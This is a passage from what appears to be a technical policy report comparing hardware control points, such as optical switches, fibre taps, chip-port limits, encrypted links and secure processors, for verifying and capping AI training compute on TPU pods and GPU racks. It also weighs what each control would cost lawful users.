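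Counting cables requires access to the building but little help from the chip's designer. It would not reveal a hidden radio transmitter or an extra network card, so Lucid Computing wants inspectors to look inside the servers at least once. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends against relying on tamper-evident seals or hardware keys alone.

### The cost to lawful users

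Isolation would interfere least with serving. Ironwood has 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, or about 12.3 terabytes per block. A model with six trillion parameters, the size in Lucid Computing's example, takes up 6 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A block could hold the model and still have about half its memory left for users' requests.

At Scher and Thiergart's suggested limit, loading such a model would take about a year and a half, so the owner would depend on the occasional full-speed periods they allow. Lucid Computing proposes a much looser cap of 1 gigabit per second (125 megabytes per second) for each pod, averaged over a minute. At that rate, loading would take about 13 hours, but the cap is nearly ten times the bandwidth required for low-communication training of a Llama-sized model.

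Lucid Computing accepts this because its design aims to stop only models much larger than today's. It estimates that the restrictions would make training a 60-trillion-parameter model take at least 350 times as long. This figure comes from an AI-generated analysis of a system that nobody has built or attacked. Part of the slowdown arises because the model's training state would fill the memory of 36 to 71 of the 72-GPU racks in the example, so its parts would have to communicate through the cap. An undivided Ironwood superpod has enough memory to hold it all, so on Google's machines the design would work only if the owner also isolated the blocks.

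The design would also make some work harder for users. A router would send each request to a randomly chosen pod, to stop pods from passing intermediate results to one another. Pods could only answer these requests. A computer outside the pod would have to run any web search or code for the model and send the result back as a new request. Lucid Computing calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers. It expects little trouble for ordinary text generation but much more for interactive debugging, fine-tuning and direct access to stored data.

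Lawful training would suffer most. At 16 bytes per parameter, an isolated Ironwood block could train a model with at most about 770 billion parameters, and fewer once memory is set aside for intermediate results. It would run at only 1/144 of the superpod's speed. More than a quarter of the jobs in Google's one-day TPU v4 sample fit in one block. Jobs of that size could continue as before, but larger ones would have to shrink or move.

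Repairs would become harder too. If Ironwood's host computers fail as often as those in TPU v4 pods, each block would lose a host about every 78 days. Google now replaces a failed block by turning mirrors, but an isolated block would have to wait for a repair. A fixed set would add another delay, because someone would have to authorise any replacement chip. O'Gara and colleagues list how to authorise replacements securely as an open research question.

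To reduce these costs, a government could leave a few superpods undivided for approved training and permanently station inspectors there. This is why Scher and Thiergart consider it an advantage that limits in network equipment are easy to change.

### Control of the optical switches

Google could limit the size of jobs without changing any cables by restricting the connections its optical switches make. The Pod Manager, which already rejects plans that use faulty ports, would need a rule to reject plans with too many blocks.

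The rule could be fairly precise. Ten Ironwood blocks, or 640 chips, would perform about 9.2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, just below the EU threshold. A treaty that banned runs above 10^24 would have to limit each job to a single block. Either limit would have to count blocks that a job used one after another.

Google could probably add such a rule with a software update, because the switches and their control software already exist. The owner would keep the benefits of optical switching, such as bringing in a spare block after a failure, and a lawful user with permission could have a larger slice within minutes. But the regulator would need Google's cooperation, or the buyer's if the buyer controlled the switches, and some way to check that the owner was running the approved software.

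An optical circuit switch (OCS) cannot enforce a bandwidth cap, even by connecting blocks only briefly. A TPU v4 block can send 4.8 terabytes per second over its 96 links. At Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 kilobytes per second, a full day's allowance is 10.8 gigabytes, which the block could send in about 2 milliseconds, and the switch's mirrors take milliseconds to move. The OCS can therefore only usefully connect blocks at full speed or disconnect them.

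The owner could also bypass the optical switches with fixed fibre. Failed blocks would take longer to replace, but the chips would communicate just as fast. Controlling the switches is therefore reliable only if inspectors also check that every rack's fibres lead to them.

A size cap on the optical switches would still need a bandwidth cap on the ordinary network. For a ten-block group of 640 chips, serving and low-communication training need about the same bandwidth, so a bandwidth cap loose enough for full-speed serving would do little to stop such groups from training together.

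### Optical modules and fibre

An optical module handles data electrically before sending it as light, so a specially designed one could in principle count the data, slow it down or refuse to connect to an unapproved partner. Such a module would work without packet switches, and an owner could fit it to existing machines because modules are removable. Google would have to help, since the module would need to distinguish data from the idle signals on Google's own type of link.

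Ordinary slow modules would not be a tight enough limit. Even if each of a block's 96 links ran at only 40 gigabits per second, the oldest speed Google's optical switches have carried, together they could send 480 gigabytes per second. That is more than three times what ordinary training of Llama needed at the boundary of a 128-chip pod.

Another option is to tap the fibre by diverting some of its light to a separate recording device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would compute hashes, short codes that fingerprint the data. An auditor could later ask the owner for the original data and check that it matched the hashes. The taps would not slow training, but they could provide evidence of it. The auditor would need a secure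 way to examine the data, whereas a bandwidth limit reveals only how much the owner sends.

Taps on the links inside a pod would be harder. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, says it is still unclear whether the remaining light would need amplification and how to handle data that a link spreads over several lanes. A splitter that diverted half the light would cause a 3-decibel loss, more than a Palomar switch usually causes.

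The amount of data is also a problem. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt to hash all the traffic arriving on a 400-gigabit connection. A server with 32 processor cores could keep up when the packets were large. The fastest method on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, reached only about 162 gigabits per second because the data had to cross the card's memory twice.

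A TPU v4 pod has 3,072 optical links, each carrying 400 gigabits per second in both directions. If each direction of a link needed its own server, hashing all the traffic would take 6,144 servers, six times the number of host computers in the pod. Amodo Design thinks programmable chips could make the equipment much smaller, and inspectors might need to sample only some of the links. Even so, taps seem better suited to the data centre's outer connections than to the inside of a pod.

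### The edge of the server tray

A limit could also go in each server tray, where the tray's data enters the wider network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that used DPUs to limit each tray's bandwidth. They take its success as evidence that such limits are viable.

Limiting bandwidth is easier than hashing because the device only has to count bytes, so the slow hashing results aren't evidence against this design. An owner could add suitable cards to many existing GPU servers. Two governments that distrusted each other might each install a device, with the two connected in series, as Lucid Computing suggests for the limiters in its design. The owner would have to allow this, and someone would have to prevent tampering afterwards.

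Traffic on the direct links between chips would bypass a DPU installed in place of a network card. An Ironwood tray holds four chips with six link ports each. Four links join the chips to one another and use eight of the 24 ports. The other 16 ports connect to other trays and can together carry about 1.6 terabytes per second in each direction. A Trainium2 tray has two chips and ten direct links to other trays. Those links have a combined rate of about 1 terabyte per second, compared with about 50 gigabytes per second through the tray's network cards. Even in a switched GPU rack, NVLink traffic leaves the tray without passing through a network card.

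On all three machines, the tray device would therefore limit roughly the same traffic as a governed switch in the scale-out network. Its main advantage is that it acts before traffic from different trays mixes. It would still work if the owner replaced the packet switches between GPU servers with optical ones, as in Opus.

### The chip's ports and router

Every direct link ends at a chip's port, so a limit there would work regardless of the cables or switches in between. A TPU's router could forward packets only to approved chips, or slow the ports that lead out of its group. In a 64-chip TPU block, 96 of the 384 ports lead out.

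The circuits that slow data could be small. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes a limiter, adaptable to other buffers on the chip, that lets a GPU's cache send at most one response in a chosen number of clock cycles. A related circuit, which delays requests to the cache, would need 10,680 one-bit storage elements on an Nvidia A100, a tiny part of the chip. These designs limit access to the cache, not traffic between chips, so they show only that throttling takes little space, and keeping the owner from changing the setting would be harder.

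A size cap in the chip also has to suit the layout of the fabric. On a torus, each chip has six neighbours whether the machine has 64 chips or 9,600, so an adjustable cap that counted only direct partners would not limit the machine's size. Counting the entries in each chip's forwarding table would be unreliable too, since each table in Google's 4,096-chip TPU v3 machine needed to list only 158 other chips. The cap would have to apply to the whole connected group, so each chip would need a trustworthy list of the group's members.

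Existing chips have some parts that a limit could use. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already counts the data that crosses NVLink, but such counters are weak against a determined owner because Nvidia designed them for debugging. Google might be able to restrict existing TPUs by changing the software that fills in their forwarding tables. A more secure limit would probably need new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. A limit on ports might take about as long.

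### Links that work only with approved partners

O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all the data that leaves an AI chip through its links. A trusted body would give decryption keys only to approved groups of chips. An unapproved chip could still receive the signal, but it couldn't read the data. The scheme would work over direct links, optical switches and packet switches.

The body that issued the keys would know which chips could communicate, but not how much data they exchanged. It would also have to approve whole groups of chips, because gradient averaging on a torus needs only exchanges between neighbours. If it approved one pair at a time, it could unknowingly authorise a machine of any size.

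Some of the hardware exists. The H100 can encrypt data on its PCIe connection to the host computer, and O'Gara and colleagues expect NVLink ports to need similar encryption circuits if Nvidia wants to keep customers' data confidential across several GPUs. Encrypted links also make models harder to steal, which gives owners their own reason to want them. Chips without these circuits could instead authenticate one another at random times, but this would be less secure.

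Encryption has a drawback on switched fabrics that save time by adding gradients inside the switches. A switch cannot add numbers encrypted in the ordinary way, so it would need keys as well, and the regulator would have to trust the switch.

The scheme depends on every approved device remaining secure. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could be enough to connect groups that should be separate, because each group can average its gradients before sending them out. They add that data might instead travel through the host computers. Encrypted links would therefore still need a bandwidth cap on the ordinary network, and inspections to confirm there were no other connections.

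### A secure processor beside each chip

The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), a proposal Petrie and colleagues published in 2024, goes further than a limit on links. A secure processor sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor monitors the chip's instructions and all the data going in and out. If someone opens the enclosure, the device can erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip.

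The processor could allow its chip to communicate only with a fixed set of other chips. It could also count operations, or save copies of the chip's memory to compare with the work the owner declared. These abilities matter for a TPU pod because they don't require dividing it. A regulator could in principle let a superpod serve users at full speed and still detect whether it was training a model.

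Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready in less than two years and then fit onto existing chips. Ansari is more cautious and says the design still needs research and development. The design's proposers are confident that some variant is feasible, but acknowledge that early versions might have to be less secure and that strong physical protection could take several years.

Speed may also be a problem. An Ironwood chip can send about 600 gigabytes per second over its six links, as much as twelve 400-gigabit network cards. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much a processor handling all of a chip's data would slow it down. Adding an enclosure to existing TPUs would also require access to all six links on a densely packed tray, and Google would have to share details of how those links work.

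The table compares what each control point could do on three fabrics.

| Control point | Switched GPU rack | Trainium2 server | TPU pod | Can owners add it to existing machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governed packet switches | Cap all traffic between GPUs, if they include the switches inside the rack | Cap traffic between 64-chip UltraServers | Cap traffic between pods | Yes, where packet switches are separate boxes |
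| Inspectors and cabling | Confirm that all outside links pass through governed switches | Confirm removal of the 64 cables that join four servers into an UltraServer | Isolate 64-chip blocks by checking 96 fibres each | Yes |
| OCS controller | No use in a standard rack | No use, because there is no OCS | Cap job size in steps of 64 chips, but not bandwidth | Yes, through software |
| Special optical modules | Limit optical links between racks | Limit optical links in the EFA network | Limit links between blocks | Probably, after someone develops them |
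| Tray device in place of a network card | Cap traffic between racks, but miss NVLink | Cap EFA traffic, but miss ten direct links per tray | Cap ordinary network traffic, but miss 16 direct links per tray | Yes for many GPU servers; others may need custom cards |
| Chip ports and router | Limit all links, with Nvidia's or AMD's help | Limit all links, with Amazon's help | Limit all links, with Google's help | Partly, through software; a secure version probably needs new chips |
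| Encrypted links | Restrict GPUs to approved groups | Restrict chips to approved groups | Restrict chips to approved groups, even over fixed fibre | Only if the ports have encryption circuits |
| Secure processor (FlexHEG) | Control links and check the work itself | Control links and check the work itself | Control links and check the work itself, without dividing the pod | Possibly, after more research |
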